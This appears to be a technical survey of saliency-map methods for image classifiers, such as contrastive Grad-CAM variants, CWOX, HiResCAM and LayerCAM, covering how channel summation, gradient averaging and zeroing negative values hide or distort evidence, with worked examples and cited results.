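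Eriksson and colleagues also found that contrast makes little difference when one class dominates. On bird photographs where the second class had a share below 10%, the top class had an average share of 0.985. Keeping only the positive pixels left the top class at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map. Its share had hardly any room to rise, but the two maps also looked the same. They explain that in such cases the second class is often no more likely than the third, so the weights spread over many rivals whose attributions largely cancel. They still see a use for contrast when a confident network is wrong and someone wants to compare its answer with the correct one.

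One part of the reproduction failed. The reproduced heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones. The reproducers attributed this to an undocumented difference in how Wang and Wang drew the maps.

Results were mixed on a vision transformer, an architecture in which distant image patches can exchange information from the first layer on. Most Grad-CAM maps made no sense, probably because a position inside the network no longer corresponds closely to an image patch. Attention rollout, which traces the exchanges back to the input, worked better. On a photograph of food, it marked the noodles for pad thai and the rice for a rice dish, and explaining the probability made the marked regions more precise.

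### Choosing the alternative

In weighted contrast, the network's logits determine which rival classes count. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, instead let the user ask "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the network's answer and Q is a class the user chooses. For an image of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM marked the body, while the map for "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" marked the neck.

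The method pretends that Q is the correct label and computes the gradient of the training loss, which measures how the network would have to change to answer Q. With the usual loss for classifiers, −log P_Q, this gradient is

Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂a − ∂S_Q/∂a

The first term is the average gradient of all classes, weighted by their probabilities, and the second is the gradient of the alternative. The whole expression replaces the logit's gradient in Grad-CAM. In the dog example, the map for "why Labrador rather than beagle?" has values of −0.01 for the body and 1.76 for the ears. With cat as the alternative, the values are 4.99 for the body and 0.76 for the ears, almost the same as in the single-class map.

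That similarity occurs whenever the features in the picture contribute nothing to Q, because the second term then vanishes and the first is the same for every such Q. Prabhushankar and colleagues found the same effect with a photograph of a bull mastiff. They made maps for all 999 alternatives, and most were the same, because the dog's face distinguishes a bull mastiff from a golf ball and from a minibus alike. A contrast with a boxer, a similar breed, marked the snout. A contrastive map is therefore more informative when the chosen alternative is closer to the predicted class.

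Setting Q equal to P gives a map of what keeps the network from being fully confident. The photograph also contained a cat, which this map marked.

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the target class with similar classes, as the CASE method does. It maps the logit of the target class minus γ times the logit of a similar class, and the user sets γ. With beagle as the similar class, the body scores 5 and the ears 1 when γ is 0, 2.5 and 1.5 when γ is 0.5, and 0 and 2 when γ is 1. Raising γ therefore shifts the map from the whole object to details. Zhang and colleagues report that covering the 5% of pixels brightest in the map lowered relative confidence in the class more than it did with earlier class activation methods. This measure, too, favors methods that find what sets the class apart from similar ones.

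### Contrasts within clusters of classes

All of these methods still start from one target class. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes explaining all the leading classes of an output together, using a method called contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX).

Xie and colleagues begin with two photographs of screwdrivers. GoogLeNet classified the first as a screwdriver (49%, with syringe at 38%) and the second as a syringe (50%, with screwdriver at 38%). The map for the top class alone wouldn't show a reader that another class scored close behind. Showing the second class's map as well doesn't help much, because Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes were almost identical. After they contrasted the classes, the screwdriver map marked the handle and the syringe map marked the shaft.

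Contrasting one class with all the other leading classes at once can work badly when a photograph contains several objects. For a photograph of a cello and a guitar, another network, ResNet-50, gave these probabilities: cello 83.9%, acoustic guitar 8.1%, banjo 3.6%, violin 2.1% and electric guitar 0.8%. Cello and violin are possible labels for the object on the right, and the other three for the object on the left. If a contrast map for cello weights the other four classes by their probabilities, the guitars and the banjo get 86% of the weight and violin only 14%. The map then mostly shows where the cello is, and little about why the network gave violin a lower probability than cello.

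So Xie and colleagues first sort the classes into confusion clusters, sets of classes that the network has trouble telling apart. They tried grouping classes whose saliency maps overlap, but couldn't find a threshold that worked in all cases. Instead they look at which classes appear together in the network's answers:

1. Run the classifier on the training images and write down the leading classes for each image, as if they were the words of a short document.
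2. Apply a method for finding words that often occur together. It arranges all the classes in a tree.
3. For a new photograph, take the leading classes, keep the part of the tree that contains them and cut it at the lowest level of grouping. Each piece is a cluster.

Some clusters group lookalikes, such as hare and wood rabbit, and others group things people tend to photograph together, such as a computer keyboard and a mouse. Xie and colleagues keep both kinds and treat keyboard and mouse as competing labels for one composite object.

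The explanation then has two stages. The first treats each cluster as a single class, with a probability equal to the sum of its members' probabilities and a logit of log Σ exp(S_c) over its members. It subtracts the map for all the other clusters from the cluster's own map and sets negative values to zero. In the example, this separates the cello from the guitar. The second stage compares classes within each cluster. It subtracts the map for the other members from the map for one class, again sets negative values to zero, and keeps only the pixels that the first stage marked. The map for cello against violin kept the bottom of the instrument's body, while the map for violin against cello kept the middle of the strings, which looks much the same on both instruments.

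To test the maps, Xie and colleagues deleted the brightest pixels one after another and tracked a contrastive score, the probability of the class multiplied by one minus the probability of the rivals in its cluster. They did this for 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks. They counted as bright every pixel with at least half the map's maximum value. The area under the curve should be small, because the score should fall quickly. The total drop should be large, and Xie and colleagues reduce it when a map marks too many pixels. With Grad-CAM as the underlying method, the averages were:

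| Maps | Area, ResNet-50 (×10⁻³) | Area, GoogLeNet (×10⁻³) | Drop, ResNet-50 (×10⁻²) | Drop, GoogLeNet (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each class | 7.54 | 5.93 | 6.84 | 6.56 |
| One stage, subtracting | 7.19 | 5.37 | 7.01 | 6.59 |
| One stage, multiplying | 7.68 | 6.12 | 5.22 | 5.05 |
| Two stages | 5.78 | 4.47 | 8.21 | 7.64 |

The multiplying variant, which comes from an older method, multiplies the map for the class by an inverted map of the rival classes. One sentence in the paper ranks it above the subtracting variant, but the subtracting variant does better in the paper's results.

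Subtracting in one stage was hardly better than making separate maps, so most of the improvement came from the clusters. But the score compares each class only with the others in its own cluster, which is the same comparison the second stage makes. A test of what distinguishes the cello from the guitars might well rank the methods differently. The gap was also smaller with RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the class scores. With RISE, the drop on ResNet-50 was 8.19 for separate maps and 8.97 for two stages. Two-stage maps also did best when Xie and colleagues asked people to match heatmaps with class labels.

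### Several classes in one picture

CWOX needs a separate heatmap for every leading class and every cluster. A reader could take in more at once if a single picture showed several classes, and colour is the obvious way to do that.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* criticises single-class maps and offers a multi-directional saliency map as an alternative. Olah and colleagues reduce the 1,000 attributions at each position to a few numbers and display them as colours over the image. Each number corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of classes. Positions that support similar classes get similar colours.

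This reduction discards most of the differences between classes. A screen mixes its colours from red, green and blue, so a map can show at most three independent directions out of 1,000. Common reduction methods keep the directions in which the data are largest, and for attributions these may well represent evidence that classes share. The dog's body contributes (5, 5, 0) to Labrador, beagle and cat, and the ears contribute (1, −1, 0). The largest direction is an equal mixture of Labrador and beagle. The body gets 7.1 along this direction and the ears get 0, so a map with one direction would leave out the only region that separates the two breeds. A second direction would restore the ears here, but in a photograph with many objects and many plausible classes, much larger differences could fill all three directions and leave out the small differences between breeds.

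*Explaining the Unexplained* (Kumar, Wong and Taylor, 2017) uses colour in a simpler way. Its method, CLEAR, computes a response for every class at every pixel and keeps only the strongest. The colour shows the class, and the brightness shows how strong its response is. Because the colours are not mixed, a reader can easily see that one part of a handwritten digit supports a 3 and another part supports an 8.

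This map shows only which class each region contributed to most, not how much it contributed to the others or how close they were. If the dog's body contributed 5.01 to Labrador and 5.00 to beagle, it would appear entirely in the Labrador colour, just as it would if it had contributed nothing to beagle. Adding the same amount to a region's contribution to every class would make the region brighter without changing its colour, so brightness has the same weakness here as in a single-class map of logits. People can't tell 1,000 colours apart, so the display suits problems with few classes or photographs with few plausible answers.

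Another approach does without colour and reduces the computation needed for separate maps. In *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues trained a second network that takes a photograph and outputs a mask for every class in a single pass. During training, they applied the masks of the classes the photograph contains and passed the masked photograph to the original classifier, whose weights stayed fixed. The training rewarded masks that let the classifier still recognise those classes, and that left it as uncertain as possible when it was given only the rest of the photograph. Other terms in the loss kept the masks small and smooth.

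Their test crossed the classes. They took photographs with, say, a cat, covered everything outside the mask for some class, and recorded how much probability the classifier gave to cat. These are the averages in percent, on a dataset with 20 classes:

| Masks from | No mask | Cat mask | Dog mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 72.8 | 60.6 | 6.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.8 | 43.7 | 9.0 |
| RISE | 72.8 | 49.6 | 41.9 |

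The trained cat mask keeps the cat recognisable to the classifier, and the trained dog mask hides it. Grad-CAM's dog mask hides the cat nearly as well, but its cat mask removes more of what the classifier needs to recognise the cat. With RISE, the dog mask leaves the cat almost as recognisable as the cat mask does.

This display gives each class its own picture, so no class displaces another, but the reader has to look at 20 pictures. The masks aren't contrastive. A cat mask covers what the classifier needs to identify a cat, including anything that would equally suggest a dog. Stalder and colleagues mostly tested classes that look quite different. Because the training uses the true labels, the second network may partly learn where objects are instead of what the classifier relied on. The researchers report that their masks are faithful to the classifier's predictions if the classifier performs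 very well on the training images.

### Sorting maps by the question

Different saliency maps answer different questions, and a reader can easily mistake one answer for another. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort the maps along two axes. The reference frame is either a single class or a contrast, as in "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". The granularity is either a class or a group of classes, as in "Why husky?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture might be a good answer to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" but a poor one to "Why dog and not cat?".

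They argue that existing tests mostly cover single classes, and criticize the two measures used for CWOX. Restricting the test to pixels above half the maximum assumes that a map is mostly empty, but many maps for transformers aren't. Multiplying the probabilities also makes the result hard to interpret. For example, if the rival class starts at 2%, the second factor is 0.98, so the score nearly equals the probability of the class itself.

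Elisha and colleagues replace these with four scores. Each turns the brightest pixels black in steps of 10%, from 10% to 90% of the image, and takes the area under the curve of some change in the probabilities. Here are the definitions, with the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Question | Score | Quantity tracked | IIA | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why sports car and not convertible? | CCS | Gap between the two classes | 25.1 | 22.6 |
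| Why sports car and not other cars? | CGC | Half of: the fall of the class plus the average rise of the others | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Why car? | PGS | Average fall of the classes in the group | 46.2 | 42.6 |
| Why car and not truck? | CGS | Half of: the average fall in one group plus the average rise in the other | 36.4 | 32.5 |

Existing saliency methods can be adapted to compare or combine classes by changing the target. The target is the difference between two class scores for a contrast, and the sum of the class scores for a group.

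Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) adds up gradients along paths through several layers of the network. It came first on all four scores across all four networks and three datasets. Ordinary integrated gradients came last among the methods for convolutional networks, with a CCS of 13.5 on ResNet-50.

The scores in different rows measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which question is harder. Elisha and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the high values in the last two rows that groups are easier to explain than single classes. Suppose that, in their group of ten car classes, blackening the pixels moves a probability of 0.8 from sports car to convertible. The gap between the two classes then changes by 1.6. The quantity behind CGC is half the sum of 0.8 and 0.8/9, or about 0.44. The quantity behind PGS is zero, because the probability stays within the group.

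The scale of the scores is also puzzling. Every group has at least five classes, and probabilities sum to one, so the average probability in a group can't fall by more than 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A PGS of 46.2 can't be an average fall in percentage points, then, although that is the natural reading of the formula. Comparing methods within one row still makes sense if the same calculation produced all its scores.

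The groups come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and may not match the classes a network confuses. Xie and colleagues point out that screwdriver and syringe are far apart in WordNet but close together in the tree they built from the network's outputs. Contrasting screwdriver with its WordNet group would leave out syringe, the rival class that mattered in both photographs.

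The ranking of methods also needs some caution, because three of the paper's authors, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, developed IIA. IIA was also usually the best on older measures that other groups had designed, but it came third on the drop in contrastive score, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure is flawed, but it could equally mean that IIA's lead depends on how one measures contrast.

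## What is lost when channels are added up at each position

Choosing a contrast as the target changes the numbers that go into a heatmap, but the software still adds them up in the same way. At layer mixed4d, the attributions of 528 channels at each position end up as one colour. Write a_pk for the activation of channel k at position p, and g_pk for the gradient of the class logit with respect to that activation. The spatial attribution of the position is then

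M_p = Σ_k a_pk · g_pk

GoogLeNet's activations are never negative, so each channel's term in the sum takes its sign from the gradient. A detector that fires strongly may lower the class score, and its negative term then cancels an equally large positive term from another channel.

### Two computations with the same totals

Suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, with these attributions to one class:

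| | Channel A | Channel B | Sum, shown in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum per channel | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The map leaves position 1 blank, although the strongest signals in the layer are there. Now compare a second network:

| | Channel A | Channel B | Sum, shown in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
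| Sum per channel | 4 | −2 | 2 |

In the second network, nothing happens at position 1, and both detectors act at position 2. The position sums and channel sums are the same as in the first network, so a reader who has both the heatmap and the list of channels can't tell the two apart. But if the attributions are exact, switching off channel A at position 1 lowers the logit by 3 in the first network and changes nothing in the second.

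Every table with these sums has the form (t, −t; 4 − t, t − 2), but the sums don't determine t, which is 3 in the first network and 0 in the second. With P positions and K channels, the entries in the first P − 1 rows and K − 1 columns can take any values, and the sums then fix the last row and column. That leaves (P − 1)(K − 1) free numbers. For mixed4d this is 195 × 527 = 102,765 out of 103,488, so the two summaries together fix only 723.

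The count probably overstates the practical loss. Many of the free numbers may be close to zero. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also notes that channels and positions often act in highly correlated ways. When they do, far fewer numbers would describe most of the table.

If the 528 contributions at a position were independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, the absolute value of their sum would typically be about 4% (one divided by the square root of 528) of the sum of their absolute values. With 30 active channels, it would be about 18%. Real contributions aren't random, and if most detectors on a dog's head add to the "Labrador retriever" score, little will cancel there. This ratio can be calculated at each position in any image, and a lower value means more cancellation. In the first table, it is 0 at position 1 and 1 at position 2.

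### Grad-CAM's three losses

Grad-CAM loses more than the plain sum does. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches it in its original form:

α_k = (1/P) Σ_p g_pk

L_p = max(0, Σ_k α_k · a_pk)

The first line averages each channel's gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel. The second multiplies each activation by its channel's weight, adds up the channels at each position and replaces negative results with zero. Averaging discards where the gradient was high or low, adding up discards how much each channel contributed, and replacing negative results with zero discards any net evidence against the class.

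If a single channel has activations of 3 and 1 at two positions, with gradients of +1 and −1, the average gradient is 0, so the Grad-CAM map is 0 at both positions. Multiplying each activation by the gradient at its position gives 3 and −1.

Averaging the gradients can also brighten a position that doesn't affect the logit. Suppose a channel has activations of 1 and 3 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and 0. Only the first position affects the logit, but the average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the positions 0.5 and 1.5, which makes the second three times as bright as the first.

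Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for all positions, so a channel's contribution to the map always has the same shape as its activations. The map therefore shows where the channels that matter for the class were active, which may not be where their activity affected the class score.

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes the flaw as a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires that a part with no effect on the output get no attribution. Grad-CAM can violate this axiom whenever the gradient varies across positions. The proposed fix is to apply integrated gradients to the positions, fading them in together from a blank background.

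#### When averaging does no harm

Averaging costs nothing if all the gradients of a channel are equal. They are equal at the last convolutional layer of a network that averages each channel over the positions and then applies one linear layer. The logit there is

S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/P) Σ_p a_pk + b

and its gradient is w_k/P at every position. Grad-CAM, activation times gradient and the older class activation mapping (CAM), which reads the weights w_k directly from the network, then give the same map up to a constant factor. GoogLeNet, the ResNets and the DenseNets belong to this type.

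*Grad-CAM* presents its method as a generalisation of CAM to other types of network, which are the ones where the gradient can vary. Many of the paper's tests used VGG-16 and AlexNet, which have several fully connected layers after the convolutions. The gradient can also vary at earlier layers of any network, such as mixed4d.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, drop the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels. They then set negative sums to zero for display. Up to that last step, their method is the same as the spatial attribution that Olah and colleagues had used two years earlier. Draelos and Carin add a proof of when the result is exact.

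The proof covers networks whose convolutions lead straight into one fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for each channel at each position:

S_c = Σ_p Σ_k w_pk · a_pk + b

The gradient with respect to a_pk is w_pk, so activation times gradient gives the terms the network adds up. The position sums plus the constant b equal the logit. If all the weights at a position are zero, the map is zero there. Grad-CAM replaces each w_pk with the channel's average weight, which the network never uses to compute the logit.

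Draelos and Carin describe HiResCAM as guaranteed to highlight only locations that the network used. It can still miss some of those locations, because it adds up the channels at each position. If the contributions at a position are 3 and −3, they cancel and HiResCAM leaves the position blank, even though the network uses it. The guarantee also doesn't extend to earlier layers or to networks that end in several fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that would provide the guarantee for every network while still distinguishing classes.

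#### How far the two maps differ

The experiments used a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, both altered to end in one fully connected layer without the averaging step. Otherwise the two methods would have produced the same maps. The images came from PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines of objects from 20 classes.

The first experiment measured the distance between each method's map and a reference map of the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, and Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. The proof shows that HiResCAM's map is the reference map for these networks, so its distance of 0 isn't an experimental finding. Grad-CAM's distances show that averaging changed the maps, but not whether a reader would notice.

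People noticed the difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps when Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers both maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class, collecting 3,750 answers. Workers chose the Grad-CAM map as bigger more often than the HiResCAM map for 16 of the 20 classes, and as more focused on the object for 18. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

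The Grad-CAM maps also matched the outlines slightly better. The overlap, as a share of the area covered by either the map or the outline, averaged 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin argue that such overlap should never count as evidence that an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map marks the tracks and overlaps little with the train's outline. They think Grad-CAM's tendency to spread over the object makes it useful for outlining objects but misleading as an explanation of the network.

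The paper also gives examples from a network trained on chest scans. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM gave the impression that the network had relied on the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw the Grad-CAM map would probably distrust the network. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Marks on parts the network can't see

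A stricter test needs an image region that is known to have no influence. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network similar to VGG-16 that cannot use the bottom of the image. The last convolutional layer had 14 rows of positions, and they permanently set the next layer's weights for the bottom nine rows to zero. As a result, the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the answer. The network still classified 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

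They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one in the invisible strip. One set joined pieces of real photographs, and an image generator produced the other. To score a map, they took the square root of the sum of its squared values within the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map would score 0, and an evenly bright one about 0.49. These are the averages for the joined photographs:

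| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.000 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.199 |
| AblationCAM | 0.210 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.238 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.327 |
| EigenCAM | 0.517 |

Every method that gives a channel the same weight at all positions marked the invisible animal to some extent. Grad-CAM's score is a little under half that of an evenly bright map. EigenCAM's score is slightly higher than the evenly bright map's, so its maps did not reflect the block. Results on the generated pictures were similar.

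HiResCAM got a perfect score, but its maps were blank over the lowest 61% of the image when only the lowest 24% was invisible to the model. The pixels in between can still influence the answer, because they feed into positions higher up through overlapping patches. A blank position in the last layer therefore doesn't prove that the pixels under it had no effect.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that a small untrained network with random weights has the same problem. If the layer has more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including the half that the network can't see. In that half, the expected value is positive only because Grad-CAM's last step sets negative values to zero. Before that step, the sum is as likely to be negative as positive, because the random weights are centred on zero. The experiment with the trained network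 is therefore better evidence of what happens in practice.

### XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

Other methods in the family keep the final sum over channels but choose the weights differently. XGrad-CAM still has one weight per channel, but positions where the channel is more active count for more in the average. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the formula:

α_k = Σ_p (a_pk / Σ_q a_qk) · g_pk

Multiplying this weight by the channel's activations and summing over positions cancels the denominator and leaves Σ_p a_pk · g_pk, the channel attribution. So before negative values are set to zero, XGrad-CAM preserves each channel's total and spreads it over the image in proportion to the channel's activation at each position. HiResCAM instead preserves each position's total across channels.

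LayerCAM gives every activation its own weight, max(0, g_pk), which is the gradient where it is positive and zero elsewhere. Applied to the two single-channel examples from above, the methods give these maps:

| | Activations 3, 1; gradients 1, −1 | Activations 1, 3; gradients 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 3, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
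| LayerCAM | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the first example, XGrad-CAM marks the second position as evidence for the class, although it counts against it. In the second example, XGrad-CAM brightens the unused position, as Grad-CAM does, which fits its score in the invisible-strip test.

LayerCAM removes negative terms before adding up the channels, so nothing can cancel. For the two tables at the start of this section, it gives positions 1 and 2 the values 3 and 2 in the first network and 0 and 4 in the second, so a reader could tell the networks apart. But position 1 becomes the brightest spot in the first network's map, and a reader would take it for the main reason for the answer, even though the evidence there for and against the class is exactly balanced.

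LayerCAM weights each position separately, so it can also use earlier layers, which have finer grids. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that combining shallow and deep layers brings out more detail, but noise from the gradients of several layers accumulates in the map.

Using one weight per channel is still common enough that researchers cite it as a reason to develop new methods. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) criticises existing methods for scoring channels from gradients pooled over positions, which makes a channel that responds to a small relevant structure look much like one with diffuse activations. It proposes choosing the channels separately for each image. That might remove channels that add little to the class, but it doesn't prevent the remaining ones from cancelling each other.

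### Negative values

Selvaraju and colleagues said they set negative values to zero because they wanted only features with a positive influence, and because negative pixels probably belong to other classes. They tested this step by using the maps to draw boxes around objects. The boxes were wrong for 59.7% of ImageNet images with the step and 75.0% without it.

That is a strong result for finding objects, but the error on the same test also fell, to 58.2%, when Selvaraju and colleagues took the absolute value of every derivative before averaging, which mixes evidence for and against the class. They noted that these maps looked slightly worse, and that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so failing to distinguish classes hardly raises a map's error. A low error rate on this test is therefore weak evidence that a rule treats signs correctly.

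The step can hide a lot. When Eriksson and colleagues left it out, the negative areas of the Grad-CAM maps were much bigger than the positive ones in all the pictures they selected, so an ordinary display would have left most of each map blank.

*Grad-CAM* also describes a second map, made with the gradients negated, that lets a reader recover this part of the lost information. It marks the regions that lower the class score, so the two maps together show the signed sum at every position. They don't show what cancelled within a position, and where the terms cancel completely, both maps are zero. Showing this requires adding up the positive and negative terms separately. The first table would then give 3 and −3 at position 1, and 2 and 0 at position 2. The second would give 0 and 0 at position 1, and 4 and −2 at position 2.

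*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) separates the terms in this order when it makes its contribution maps, but then displays only the positive ones. The reader still can't tell a position with strong evidence for and against from one with only evidence in favour.

Dropping negative values also makes the shift problem worse. Suppose a channel has a weight of 0.4 for Labrador, and someone subtracts 1 from its weight for every class. The Labrador weight becomes −0.6, and a region that only this channel had made bright goes blank, although no prediction changes. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) calls this sign collapse. A signed map would still mark the region, but with a negative value.

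### Red, green and blue

A pixel map involves the same choice on a smaller scale. Software has to combine the three colour values at each pixel into one number, and the usual rules for doing this measure different things.

If a pixel's derivatives are 0.05 for red, −0.05 for green and 0 for blue, their sum is 0. This correctly describes how the logit responds when all three values rise equally and the pixel gets lighter. The largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues used, is 0.05, the effect of changing only the most influential colour. The sum of the absolute values is 0.10, the combined effect if red and green each change in the direction that raises the logit. The network is therefore sensitive to the pixel's hue but not to its brightness, and a map based on the signed sum would show nothing at this pixel.

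Both rules that use absolute values also remove the distinction between evidence for and against a class. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* offers two options, showing absolute values or highlighting positive and negative contributions separately, but neither shows which colour was responsible. If the values are activations or colours multiplied by gradients, their sum again has a clear meaning as the pixel's total contribution. The contribution maps of 2026 average the three colours instead, which only divides this total by three.

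### What a sum gets right

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that any way of grouping the cube loses information, including the groupings used in its own displays. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise argue that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the network, which nobody could easily read.

The sum is a reasonable summary of the channels at a position. If one linear layer follows the activations, setting every channel at a position to zero lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions. For position 1 in the first table, the logit doesn't change at all, so the blank correctly shows the position's total contribution. The sum of absolute values would be 6, which measures the combined size of the contributions but overstates the effect of removing the position.

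The Shapley value from game theory gives the same number. It is a standard rule for dividing a total among contributors, and it averages each one's effect over all the orders in which they could join. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) connects class activation maps to this rule. If the logit is a plain sum over positions, the order makes no difference, so a position's Shapley value is its own sum over channels.

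The sum is misleading only if a reader takes a blank position to mean that the network detected nothing relevant there. In layers further from the output, activation times gradient only estimates how much removing a position would change the logit, and the actual change may differ.

This defence covers HiResCAM's sum but not Grad-CAM's averaging, which changes the positions' totals whenever the gradient varies between positions. Averaging has the practical advantage of removing noise from the gradients, but it also removes any real differences between positions. GoogLeNet's pooling layers add noise and checkerboard patterns to the gradients, which Olah and colleagues had to smooth out for their own spatial maps. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern in networks whose convolutions move two pixels at a time, which arises because neighbouring pixels are then multiplied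 by different weights.

### How much of the loss anyone has measured

Draelos and Carin's distances and the invisible-strip scores measure the effect of fixed channel weights. Herdt and colleagues address more directly what could be gained from a better map. They reduced the checkerboard noise, computed maps at hidden layers, and compared these maps with Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

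They used two tests on 500 ImageNet images. Deletion greys out the brightest pixels first and takes the area under the curve of the class score, so low values are good. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the brightest pixels first, so high values are good. The best results for DeepLift, which attributes the difference between an image's score and that of a reference image, were:

| | Insertion, DeepLift | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, DeepLift | Deletion, Grad-CAM |
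|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.679 | 0.648 | 0.045 | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.706 | 0.684 | 0.044 | 0.147 |

DeepLift did better in all four comparisons, with a clear lead on deletion. But the comparisons favored DeepLift, which used the best of many layers and several versions of the network, chosen separately for each test, while Grad-CAM used one layer of the original network. The attribution method and the layer both changed, so one can't credit the gain to either alone.

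More fundamentally, tests of this kind can't detect what is lost by summing over channels. They rank pixels for removal by a single number each, so they use only the finished map. The two networks at the start of this section have the same map, so the tests would remove their pixels in the same order. Measuring the loss would require switching off individual channels at individual positions and checking how well a reader or a program predicts the result from the map alone.

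The information lost by adding up channels is harder to isolate in vision transformers, because attention has already mixed information from different patches before the channels are combined. Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer by treating the outputs of a late attention block as a grid of positions and averaging over the channels, so their experiment can't show how much information was lost in the averaging alone. For a common model of this type, with 14 by 14 patches and 768 channels, the sums at each position and for each channel together leave 149,565 of 150,528 numbers undetermined.

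Activations in a transformer can also be negative, so the sign of the gradient alone doesn't show whether a channel counts for or against a class. An activation of −2 with a gradient of −1 contributes +2 to the logit, but LayerCAM would discard it because the gradient is negative. An activation of −2 with a gradient of +1 counts against the class, but would pass LayerCAM's filter. Separating evidence for and against a class therefore requires the sign of the product of activation and gradient.

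## How important regions of an image go unmarked

Cancellation between channels is one reason a saliency map can leave a region dark even though the network relied on it. A region can also go unmarked because other evidence could replace it, because it resembles the method's comparison image, because the grid is coarse, or because of how software turns numbers into colours. In the blocked-strip test, methods made the opposite mistake and marked animals that couldn't affect the network's output. A test that detects one of these mistakes can easily miss the other.

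### Redundant evidence

Suppose two regions of a photograph supply amounts x₁ and x₂ of evidence for a class, and the class score is

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Suppose a score is the sum of two regions' values, capped at 1, and both values are 1. Small changes to either value don't move the score, so both gradients are 0 and a gradient map is blank. Occluding one region at a time also misses them, because removing either one lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and leaves the score at 1. Removing both lowers the score to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes this function to show that both kinds of method can fail on the same input.

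Saturation and redundancy combine to leave important regions unmarked. Saturation affects gradients, but occlusion can handle it. For example, if the score were min(1, x) and a single region set x to 2, the gradient would be 0, but covering the region would still lower the score from 1 to 0. Redundancy, where one region makes up for the loss of another, defeats occlusion too. Covering larger patches helps when the redundant regions are adjacent, but not when they are far apart, such as a dog's head and tail. Distant regions would have to be covered together, and a 7 by 7 grid of patches has 1,176 pairs to try and about 563 trillion combinations in all.

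Integrated gradients get around saturation because they cover the whole path from the baseline image x′, usually black:

attribution of x_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The path starts at a baseline of (0, 0) and runs through the points (α, α), where the score is min(1, 2α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each region gets 0.5. DeepLift, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, gets the same result without following a path. It compares each unit's total change in output with its total change in input. The sum x₁ + x₂ rises by 2 and the score rises by 1, so DeepLift credits each region with half of its own change.

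Even so, integrated gradients can give zero to a region that the network needs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* considers min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Removing either input reduces the score from 1 to 0, but integrated gradients give the whole score to x₁ and nothing to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley value would give each input 0.5. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective, but a reader who took the zero to mean that x₂ was irrelevant would still be wrong. DeepLift's basic rule has the same problem, so Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

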